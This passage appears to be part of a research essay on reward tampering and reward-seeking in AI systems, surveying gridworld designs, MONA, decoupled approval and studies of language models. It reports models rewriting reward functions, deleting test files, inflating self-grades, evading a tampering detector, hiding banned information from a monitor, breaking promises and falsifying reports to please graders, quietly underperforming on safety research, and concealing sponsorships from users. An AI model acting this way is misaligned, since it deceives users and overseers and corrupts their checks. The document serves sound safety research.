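In the gridworld, a direct learner that trusts the user visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. If it starts with even odds that the user wants diamonds and believes the user's corrections are right 95% of the time, a correction in favour of diamonds raises its confidence to 95%. Stepping on a settings square would change the same numbers whatever the user wanted, so it provides no evidence of what the user wants. For the same reason, Goldman's expert who blindly agrees with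 a colleague adds no evidence.

The agent still has an incentive to get more information, which is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues warn that it might interrogate the user forcefully. Direct learning needs assumptions like the three above, applied to the user's corrections instead of the reward function. The designers must also specify how the user's behaviour reflects the user's wishes, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't check that specification against it. If the designers get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

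A counterfactual reward function avoids the need for that theory. The agent optimizes the reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. It predicts from experience of how the user changes the settings that this function would reward diamonds, so it gathers them. Its actions can't change what would have happened under the safe policy, so it can't gain by manipulating the reward function. The path-specific objectives for recommenders work similarly.

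This design needs all three assumptions, and it leaves the agent an incentive to make the real settings more informative about the hypothetical ones. The agent must also be able to learn how the user changes the settings, and this process must work the same way in the real and hypothetical cases. However, the agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy. Suppose the safe policy is to stay with the user, but the agent scratches the floor and the user changes the settings to penalise scratches. Under the safe policy, the agent would have scratched nothing, so the user would not have made that change.

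Both kinds of learning can take a lot of computation. As a safeguard in case the learning goes wrong, Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent ignore future changes to the learning process. It would then have no reason to stop the user from replacing that process.

### When the evidence is false

None of this prevents an agent from faking the input to its reward function. In another version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four nearby squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. By visiting a certain square, it can add a fake diamond to its view, like taping a small picture to a camera lens. The plan that earns the most reward is to cover the whole view with fake diamonds and then walk to the goal area. Judging this plan by the current reward function doesn't help, because that function also counts the fake diamonds.

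One solution is to calculate the reward from the agent's full record of actions and observations. In this gridworld, the reward function could give a reward only if the agent took one step up, moved right and stopped. This proves that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But the method isn't very practical, because a developer who could describe the right actions that exactly could program them directly.

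In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed a more promising idea, which is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that plans needs to keep track of where the diamonds are, even after covering its lens with pictures. If the reward depends on that internal record, covering the lens doesn't increase it.

The agent might instead tamper with the model that produces its beliefs. Suppose it stores 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as the pair (0.9, 0.1). If a change to the model reversed the order, the agent would store the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9), and the reward function would treat it as 10%. As before, an agent that plans for such changes may have an incentive to preserve its model, while one that ignores them has no incentive to influence the model.

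Hibbard's remedy also requires that the agent's observations sometimes reveal the truth and that the reward function interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. If the function interprets some beliefs incorrectly, the agent may still gain by forming them.

Developers can combine these designs, but they still have to choose a good reward, because the designs don't rule out gaming.

### Testing the designs

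Schmidhuber's idea had little practical testing until *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned it into a training method. When a new experience brings a surprising reward, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without it. It then compares how the two would behave, using the agent's current estimate of what is valuable. If learning from the experience would make the agent's behaviour worse by that estimate, the method discards the experience.

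The experiments used four gridworlds and three simulated movement tasks. One task was a version of rocks and diamonds with a switch that raised the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10. Standard agents exploited flaws like this one, while agents that used the new method did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. A simpler agent that learned a reward function at the start and never changed it also did well in five of the seven tasks, but failed badly where that function contained errors.

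The method needs initial experience without exploitation so that the agent can learn what the task is. It also made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower on the movement tasks. In one gridworld, a bucket made every tomato plant look watered, and the method worked only when Opryshko and colleagues supplied a model of the world that stayed accurate despite the bucket. This fits the analysis of input tampering, in which the remedy depends on the agent having accurate beliefs.

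In a different approach, a person approves or disapproves of the agent's actions. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, using a simulated 3D world where the agent had to collect apples. Movable blocks stored the feedback, so the agent could corrupt it by pushing them. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes and collected few apples.

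In the approval method, the feedback on each action already accounts for its long-term consequences, so training doesn't need to reward the agent for anything that happens later. In the experiment, a program supplied the approval, and the method reduced tampering to 18% of episodes in one type of agent. These agents no longer created opportunities to tamper, but they still used the ones they came across.

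To deal with those, Uesato and colleagues had the agent ask about one action while taking another, choosing each independently from the same policy. Suppose the user gives working a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, and tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives at that step. If the agent asks only about the action it takes, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10. If it chooses the two separately and tampers with probability $p$, the average scores are

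$$\text{asking about working: } 1 + 10p \qquad \text{asking about tampering: } 0 + 10p$$

Working scores 1 higher than tampering however often the agent tampers, so training favours working. This reduced tampering to 6% of episodes, the same rate as in an agent trained on feedback it couldn't corrupt. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every action's score. Many realistic kinds of tampering don't do this, and the argument would fail if tampering could raise its own score in particular.

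Uesato and colleagues also tried penalising the agent whenever a trained detector flagged tampering. The detector was accurate on an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent trained with the penalty learned to evade detection and tampered in 84% of episodes.

Ward, Everitt and colleagues explain why better inspection doesn't remove the incentive. They consider giving the human grader an AI helper that points out errors, or a tool for interpreting the model's internal workings. The grader's judgment still lies on the path from the model's behaviour to its reward, so the model still gains by influencing it, and now also by deceiving the helper or tool. Similarly, if a hospital has an auditor check its surgeons' records, a dishonest surgeon gains by fooling the auditor too. The auditor may well catch her, but the bonus still gives her a reason to try.

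### What language models have done

Researchers have found some tampering in language models, although most of the evidence concerns reward hacking, a broader term that also covers gaming. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models then sometimes rewrote their own reward functions without having been trained to. This happened less than 1% of the time in tasks kept out of the training. Retraining the models to stop gaming the earlier tasks didn't eliminate the tampering, and neither did training them to be harmless.

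Even a low rate could matter if training continued. A model that tampered in 0.1% of 100,000 training episodes would do so about 100 times, and each success could earn a high reward that made tampering more likely. But Uuk and colleagues point out that Denison and colleagues used an artificial sequence of tasks, which may not arise in ordinary training. They rate the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards the behaviour but has significant weaknesses. Their review covers models released up to mid-2025.

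In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied training closer to what companies do. As the title indicates, they were concerned that learning to exploit rewards could lead to wider misbehaviour.

Tests of coding agents show differences between gaming and tampering that a single rate of "reward hacking" would hide. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared agents from three companies on programming problems designed to detect reward hacking. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted or changed the test file used to check its work. Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely than the others to submit rough-and-ready solutions, which is closer to gaming. All the agents cheated far more when the problem was ambiguous.

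Researchers also need a measure of ability that the model can't corrupt. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models had permission during training to change the program that evaluated their code. The researchers measured cheating while the models still had that permission, and measured coding ability after removing it.

A model that grades its own work has an even more direct influence over its reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested this with two small models on three tasks. When the models' grades determined their reward, the grades rose substantially without a matching rise in accuracy, especially on ambiguous tasks such as summarising. Removing the path from grades to reward removed much of this inflation, although the models still tended to be overconfident. Africa and Ting caution that a model that understood its situation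 might still inflate its grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether its developer released it.

Observed and intended reward can differ without tampering. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted older safety gridworlds to text and had language models play them without telling the models the goal. In the tomato garden with the deceptive bucket, GPT-5-mini earned an average observed reward of 13.26, but only 3.41 by the true count of watered plants. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both measures. When they trained smaller models on games of this kind, the gap between observed and intended reward widened.

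A model that doesn't know the goal may simply misunderstand the game. In a boat race, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its intended score from −9.06 to 21.96, but a related model that reasons at length before acting scored 48.42 without that instruction. Misunderstanding can also make a model look safe. In a test of whether agents resist interruption, the same reasoning model scored well because it mistook the interruption square for an object to collect. We can't tell from scores like these whether a model was pursuing the reward.

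### Rewarding one step at a time

Many ways of tampering need preparation, such as interfering with a sensor now and collecting the reward later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to remove the gain from such plans. Their method's full name is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. When it trains the agent's choice at step $i$, it considers less than ordinary training does:

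$$\text{ordinary training: } r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad \text{MONA: } r_i + a_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the immediate reward and $a_i$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only by taking steps that seem sensible to the overseer. In the diagram for MONA, no path runs from the present action through later states to the quantity the agent maximises, so the path test rules out an instrumental control incentive on anything after the present step. The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's present judgment.

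In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. A grader checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the tests earn 1 either way, and the program then earns 1 with easy tests and 0.6 with thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours easy tests by 2 to 1.6. MONA trains the first step only on that step's reward, so the model gains nothing by making the tests easy. In the experiment, the model learned to write easy tests under ordinary training but not under MONA. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, according to a separate set of tests.

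In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them using only its summaries. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It didn't learn to do this under MONA, and it performed about as well as possible without that information.

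The third experiment is the closest to reward tampering. An agent on a grid earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera was supposed to end the episode after the first box. The agent could earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box. It learned to do this under ordinary training but not under MONA.

MONA almost always yields less measured reward than ordinary training, but how much this matters depends on where the extra reward came from. In the programming task it came from weak tests, and losing it did no harm. In the loan task it came from breaking a rule. Elsewhere it might come from a good strategy that the overseer doesn't understand. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol, made one move that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. A model trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move, because no human overseer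 would have approved it.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA loses no performance if the overseer can predict perfectly how valuable each action will be. If the overseer instead predicts how well an expert would do after each action, MONA does at least as well as the expert. With less accurate predictions, the agent on the grid had to look further ahead to do its task, which made it more likely to block the camera. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems because they thought developers could usually still detect and correct reward hacking.

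The overseer also has to judge actions without waiting to see how they turn out. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing the overseer's approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, and the hints about nationality came back.

This conflicts with the earlier remedy for flattery, which was to reward an AI adviser for the patient's recovery. MONA can't prevent sycophancy, because a model can flatter someone in a single answer. Waiting for the outcome helps with flattery but gives the adviser time to influence how people report it. For example, an adviser rewarded when patients reported feeling better could gain by encouraging them, over several conversations, to describe small improvements as a recovery. If the reward came instead from a doctor who approved or rejected each message without waiting for the results, the adviser would no longer gain from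 this, but it would gain by writing messages that impress doctors.

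## Do trained models act on the incentives in their training?

An AI adviser rewarded for doctors' approval would get more reward by writing messages that impress doctors, but it may never have learned to do so. The incentive theorems describe optimal policies for a given objective, and the policy a model learns in training may not be optimal.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their work on reward tampering. Following Hubinger and colleagues (2019), they distinguish outer alignment, which concerns the training process and what it rewards, from inner alignment, which concerns what the resulting model has learned to pursue. They focus "solely on outer alignment". They also model an agent that keeps learning while it acts, in the same surroundings that determine its reward, whereas an AI adviser has usually finished most of its learning before any patient consults it. Everitt and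 colleagues expect many of their results to carry over in some form to systems that gather data and learn in separate phases, but they leave the details to later work.

### One reward, several policies

An adviser trained on doctors' approval might learn either to report the better treatment or to predict what doctors believe. It might also learn a cruder rule. Suppose that in all the training cases, patients under 50 did better with exercises, older patients did better with an operation, and the doctors approved advice that fitted this pattern. A model that looked only at the patient's age would then also get the doctors' approval in every case.

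After release, the model that relies on age would recommend exercises to a 40-year-old who needs an operation. Only the model that predicts approval has learned to act on the conflict of interest that a diagram of its training would show.

Researchers call mistakes like the age rule goal misgeneralisation. A model learns an aim that fits the training cases, then pursues it competently where it no longer fits. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. In a diagram of the game, collecting the coin lies on the path to the reward, but the agent had learned to run to the right.

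### Does reward become the goal?

Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that we shouldn't expect a trained model to pursue its reward just because reward shaped it. When an answer scores well, the training algorithm strengthens whatever in the model produced that answer. The habits this produces need not aim at reward. *Physics of RL*, an essay on how reward-seeking might emerge, gives an extreme case. A model could memorise a table with a good action for every training environment, and earn high reward without representing reward at all.

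Training can strengthen tampering only after the model has tampered. A model that never tries it during training, and has learned to aim at something else, has no reason to start, even if it understands that tampering would raise its score. Similarly, many people know that a drug would give them intense pleasure and still don't take it.

The usual reply is that hard training tends to eliminate policies that don't track reward. The age rule fails once the training data include a 40-year-old who needs an operation. Developers add such cases because the standard remedy for a misgeneralised goal is to train on examples where the wrong goal and the right one lead to different behaviour. But a model that predicts the grader's preferences gets these examples right too, as long as the grader scores them correctly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues make this point in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive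 Belief Updates* (2026), and add that tracking the grader earns high reward under almost any reward function.

This reply depends on reward-seeking always being rewarded, which *Physics of RL* says happens only if the model is intelligent enough, the reward function can be inferred, and nothing penalises the extra reasoning. The added examples also wouldn't train away a model that does what its developers intend, so the reply doesn't show that training would favour a reward-seeker over such a model. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favour equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will emerge.

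Turner argues that reward-seeking needn't arise, and the critics reply that it could, so their claims are compatible. Højmark and colleagues build Turner's point into their definition by calling a policy reward-seeking only to the extent that the model represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. Under this definition, researchers have to measure whether a given model does this.

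A reward-seeking adviser might also give excellent advice. As the discussion of *Physics of RL* shows, such a model could work out what a good grader would reward and then do that. But a patient normally consults the finished model when nobody is grading it. Højmark and colleagues point out that nothing then ties a reward-seeker's behaviour to what the developers intended. If it had pursued approval only to protect some other aim, such as avoiding changes to itself, it would have no further reason to please anyone.

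### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* uses a deliberately simple mathematical model of how reward-seeking competes with other habits. In the model, each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about reward or does not. Training makes the more successful kind of attempt more common, and each kind also improves with practice. On a single task, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more successful and the habit specific to that task is slow to catch up, or if the two start out equally successful and reward-seeking improves faster.

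When a model trains on many tasks, it matters how much practice on one helps with another. If 1,000 training episodes are split evenly among 10 tasks, a trick that works on only one task gets at most 100 episodes of practice. With 500 tasks, it gets at most two. A strategy that works on every task, and improves on all of them with practice on any one, gets up to 1,000 episodes in both cases. Working out what the grader rewards could be such a strategy.

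In the model, reward-seeking can therefore start out very rare and still dominate if training includes enough different tasks. The rarer it is at first, the more tasks this takes, and plotting the number of tasks needed against the initial frequency on logarithmic axes gives roughly a straight line.

The result depends on strong assumptions, which *Physics of RL* calls unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task without thinking about reward never helps a model that does think about it. One commenter observes that arithmetic also generalises well and isn't reward-seeking, so varied training should favour many general skills, including the ones developers want. Another thinks the analysis should account for the effort of reasoning about reward. If that reasoning works only by drawing on the specific skill for each task, improving that skill may be easier.

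*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework, trait selection decomposition. It is meant to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It too predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. If so, a general-purpose assistant is more likely to track its grader than a model trained only on questions about backs.

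### Traits that spread without a reward

Training can also spread a trait that earns nothing. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Let $s$ be the amount of some trait in an answer, such as flattery, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which one step of training multiplies that answer's probability. If the trait depends only on the prompt and the answer, its average level $T$ changes by

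$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

The covariance is positive when the answers that training makes more likely tend to have more of the trait, whether or not the trait caused the reward.

Suppose half of a model's answers are cheerful and the grader rewards only accuracy. By chance, 60% of the cheerful answers are accurate and 40% of the others. One step of training multiplies the probability of each accurate answer by 1.1 and of each inaccurate one by 0.9. The share of cheerful answers becomes

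$$0.5 \times (0.6 \times 1.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9) = 0.51$$

The model has become slightly more cheerful, and it will continue to do so until cheerful answers are no more accurate than the others.

This shows a limit of the incentive tests. In a diagram of this training, cheerfulness has no path to the reward, so the test correctly rules out an instrumental control incentive on it, but the trait still spreads.

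Soubki and colleagues tested their equation on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggestion from the user, and it earned reward only for correct answers. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. They measured sycophancy as how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the user suggested it than when the user suggested a different wrong answer. The equation's estimates closely matched the changes they measured.

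The equation follows from the definitions, so the match mainly shows that researchers can estimate its terms from samples of a model's answers. The equation doesn't predict which traits will correlate with reward. In this experiment, a model that could do only 60% of the sums would score higher by copying user suggestions that were right 90% of the time. It might then keep deferring to users who were usually wrong.

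A model may also have aims that seem unrelated to its reward. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done weaker work on some safety research without saying so, and that the drop in quality was associated with the model's ethical doubts. If the doubts caused the drop, they acted like an interest that no designer had put in the objective, so studying the objective would not have revealed it.

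### Changing what a model believes about its grader

We can't tell from good behaviour alone whether a model is seeking reward. The reasoning that some models write out before answering provides some of the evidence, but not all of it. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

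Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about their graders and checked whether the models' behaviour changed too. Simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may treat the statement as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with users because it had concluded that the test's graders would reward this.

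Instead, they trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, written as if some claim about the grader were true. The documents described what graders reward but never how AI models behave, so a model couldn't pass the test by imitating behavior described in them.

In early attempts, a model that learned that graders like a certain style of code might have concluded that users like it too, and adopted it for the users' sake. Højmark and colleagues therefore taught one copy of the model that the grader preferred a certain style and users preferred the alternative, and taught another copy the reverse. If both copies followed the grader's preference, a wish to please users couldn't explain it. They ran the same comparison with OpenAI's leadership in place of users, and with a fictional European law that they expected models to care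 about least.

Most of the tests used coding style choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority, and then tried to tell which was which. This worked for the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership. But on three of four sets of tasks, the version trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to its training, since the original model already favoured the grader and the tendency to please users was the weakest of the three that they trained. That is plausible, but it leaves the method least well tested on a model that favours its users.

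They then applied it to four checkpoints (versions saved at different stages) from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed much less, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents. The trend was clear on simple programming problems but mixed on some of the more complex tasks.

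### Breaking a promise

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular file-editing tool, but it could then complete its task only by breaking that promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted tasks completed by any means. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

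| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership would treat a broken promise as a failure. It then reasoned that its answers were usually graded on whether the tests passed, and it made the promise and broke it. In a second experiment, the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports. The difference was again small early in training and large later.

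After learning that the grader rewarded completion, the late checkpoint had a promise-breaking rate of 87%, close to its rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty nearly eliminated its promise-breaking. We would expect this if the model had already learned to behave as though completion was what counted. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest, whatever they learned about the grader.

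### How this compares with a response incentive

The experiment resembles a test for a response incentive, with the grader's preference as the variable. The researchers changed what the model believed about that preference and observed whether its decision changed. They tested the model's actual policy, so they didn't need to assume training had made it optimal. The comparison is an inference from the two definitions, and Højmark and colleagues don't present their method in these terms.

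The experiment also changes two beliefs at once, unlike a simple test for a response incentive. Suppose that, in log-odds, the model starts with a tendency $b$ to break its promise, the grader's preference moves it by $g$ and the leadership's preference moves it by $l$. In the two copies, the tendencies are

$$b + g - l \qquad \text{and} \qquad b - g + l$$

and the difference between them is $2(g-l)$. On this simplified account, the grader's preference outweighed the leadership's by about 0.4 in the early checkpoint and 2.1 in the late one. A model that ignored both would score 0, but so would a model that was strongly and equally responsive to both. A large positive difference is therefore good evidence that the grader has more influence. A difference near zero doesn't establish that the grader has none.

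These percentages come from intermediate checkpoints without safety training, not from models that a patient could consult, and the evidence of a trend comes from a single run. Most of the tasks were short programming problems, and none involved advising a patient with a bad back. Højmark and colleagues caution that reward-seeking can depend on the setting, so a model might reason about graders when writing code but rely on simple habits of pleasing people in conversation.

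Safety training might make a released model less reward-seeking, or it might only teach the model which behaviour graders reward in safety tests. Højmark and colleagues worry about the second possibility, and cite earlier work in which training against misbehaviour generalised worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

They also review signs of grader awareness in other companies' models. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training and found such signs in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unstated reasoning about graders increased over training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Turner's argument, which is that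 models would earn their reward without representing it.

### A habit or a wider tendency?

A model that edits its own tests may have learned only to do that. Højmark and colleagues examined this with two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where both learned to pass by changing the test files. The training and the invented documents covered unrelated subjects. Even so, the tampering version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's supposed taste in coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

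The result for gpt-oss-120b is hard to explain if the model learned only to edit test files. Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers could use a sudden rise in this measure during training as a warning that their grader is rewarding something they didn't intend.

At least one attempt to repeat the main finding has failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a course project on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The project did not find the increase in reward-seeking. This kind of training may not always produce it. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before their method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor recipe. Together, the two studies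 don't give us a good estimate of how common reward-seeking is.

### Inferring aims from behaviour

Researchers who use causal influence diagrams have also tried to define what it means for a system to have an aim, so that others can look for one in its behaviour. *The Reasons that Agents Act*, by Ward and colleagues, defines intention with a test like the one Carey discusses, which checks whether an agent would still have reason to act the same way if someone guaranteed the outcome.

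Carey's test of the flattering adviser worked from the objective and assumed an optimal policy. We could test a trained adviser by convincing it that the patient will feel reassured whatever it recommends. If it then switches to the better treatment, it had been recommending the patient's favourite to reassure them. If it keeps recommending the favourite, it either had another reason or was following a habit. Ward and colleagues also use their definition to infer the intentions of trained agents and language models from their behaviour.

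*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by MacDermott and colleagues, describes a way to measure how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Since a real system may pursue a goal imperfectly, the method tests policies that achieve the goal to different degrees and are otherwise as random as possible, and uses the one that best predicts the system's decisions.

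In our surgery example there are two options, which the goals we consider treat alike. Let $q$ be the share of recommendations that serve the goal, where $q$ is at least one half. The score in bits is

$$1 + q \log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

An adviser that always recommends the favourite scores 1 bit, the maximum, for the goal of reassurance. It scores 0 for the goal of a good outcome, because its recommendations match the better option only half the time. If it recommended the favourite 90% of the time, its score for reassurance would fall to 0.53 bits.

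Such a score doesn't depend on what the developer says about the objective, or on whether training reached an optimal policy. But it can't separate goals that lead to the same decisions. The honest adviser, whose rating depended mostly on the outcome, always recommended the better option, so it scores 1 bit for the goal of a good outcome. It also scores 1 bit for the goal of a high rating, since the same recommendations earn the highest rating. To tell these goals apart, we would have to find or create a situation in which the best advice for recovery differs from the advice that earns the highest rating, as Højmark and colleagues did with their invented documents.

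### The surgeon's habits

A stake is an imperfect guide to people's behaviour too. In the earlier example based on medical recommendations, about four in five of the favourable recommendations by authors with conflicts would have been favourable anyway. A surgeon who owns part of a clinic may also care about her patients, her reputation and her conscience, and we can't tell from her stake which motive will prevail.

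Turner's argument has a human parallel. A surgeon might train at a hospital that pays for each operation, learn to operate readily, and then move to a post with a fixed salary. She would have no financial stake in her next recommendation and so nothing to disclose, but the habits she formed under the old payments may still influence her advice. A trained model is more like this surgeon than the one who owns part of the clinic. Its published training setup is more like a record of where she trained and how that hospital paid its staff than a statement of her present interests.

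The evidence about people is broader, since researchers have compared hundreds of sponsored and unsponsored studies but have measured reward-seeking in only a few models, mostly writing code. But an experimenter can copy a model, give the copies opposite beliefs about what earns reward, and leave nearly everything else the same, which is impossible with a surgeon. Oostrom had to look for pairs of drugs that companies and other funders had both happened to test, whereas Højmark and colleagues could make their own comparisons, though they needed OpenAI's cooperation to do so with o3.

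## What if the conflicting interest belongs to the company and not the model?

A clinic that runs an AI adviser on its website can add a line to the system prompt, which patients never see, asking the model to recommend the clinic's own surgeons. The model will often comply because its developer trained it to follow the instructions of whichever business deploys it. Its advice then serves the clinic, even though nobody rewarded the model for selling operations and it may not be pursuing reward at all.

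A shop assistant on a fixed salary is in a similar position when her manager tells her to push the shop's own brand. She earns the same whatever the customer buys, so a customer who asked only how she was paid would find no conflict of interest.

### Adding the company to the diagram

Suppose graders reward a model for answers that follow the system prompt and deal with the user's question. Let $S$ be the system prompt, $Q$ the question, $D$ the model's advice and $R$ the reward. The diagram of training is

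$$S \to D \leftarrow Q, \qquad D \to R, \qquad S \to R \leftarrow Q$$

This diagram admits a response incentive on the system prompt, so the advice may depend on what the prompt contains. But the diagram has no node for what the patient buys, so it can't show an incentive to influence the purchase. An analyst could correctly conclude that training never rewarded sales, then wrongly assume that the finished adviser won't promote anything.

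To find the clinic's interest, we need a second diagram, for the period after training. Let $K$ be what a sponsor pays for each sale, $B$ what the user buys and $G$ the company's earnings. The system prompt is now the company's decision, and its earnings are the utility:

$$K \to S \to D \to B \to G, \qquad K \to G$$

Training has finished, so the model's policy is fixed and its advice is an ordinary variable. If we also treat how the user reacts to the advice as fixed, the company is the only decision-maker, and the tests for a single decision apply. The advice and the purchase both lie on the path from the prompt to the company's earnings, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on each. If users might learn to distrust the adviser, we would need a causal game instead.

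The sponsor's payment affects the advice only by changing the prompt the company writes, unless the prompt also mentions the payment. In a made-up example, an adviser with a neutral prompt recommends an operation to the 20 patients in 100 who need one. With a prompt that favours the clinic, it recommends an operation to 60. If every patient follows the advice and the clinic makes $5,000 on each operation, the second prompt earns the clinic an extra $200,000. If the clinic makes only $50 on each, the prompt earns it an extra $2,000. A clinic that expected to lose $10,000 in goodwill by using this prompt would write it in the first case but not in the second. With the prompt in place, the adviser recommends 60 operations whether the clinic makes $5,000 or $50 on each.

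### Selling the more expensive flight

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (April 2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues tested how 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, behave when a company gives them such a prompt. Each model played a travel assistant on a booking website, and a user asked it for a flight from New York to Mumbai. It could choose between two economy flights with similar times. The sponsoring airline's flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the other cost $500 to $699. Wu and colleagues describe the sponsored flight as nearly twice as expensive, though the midpoints of the two ranges give a ratio of about 2.25.

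In the system prompt, the researchers named three sponsoring airlines and asked the model to favour them. They picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's bias towards a particular airline couldn't explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The table gives the results for five of them. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the user had already asked to book the cheaper flight. It gives the share of replies that didn't disclose the sponsorship, counting only those that brought up the sponsored flight anyway.

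| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Concealed the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

On average, the models concealed the sponsorship 65% of the time. The model that recommended the sponsored flight least often was also the least likely to mention the sponsorship, so a good result on one measure is weak evidence of a good result on the other. Models concealed the price much less often, in 21% of replies on average, and Wu and colleagues found no false statements about cost, duration or stops. Some models still described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user had asked for. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in about 95% of replies, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

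Wu and colleagues call the prompt a suggestion that leaves the model free to decide, but one version ends with "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines" and the airlines' names, which sounds like an instruction. A model that complied may simply have been following instructions. The results are therefore better evidence of how far models defer to the company than of whether they prefer sponsors, though deference alone is enough to cause the problem for the user.

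Models don't always defer to the company, though. In a third experiment, users in financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote two payday lenders, which offer short, expensive loans that can trap people in debt, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models tested mentioned the lenders in more than 60% of replies. Claude 4.5 Opus mentioned them in at most 1%, which suggests that training can teach a model to put the user's welfare ahead of such a request.

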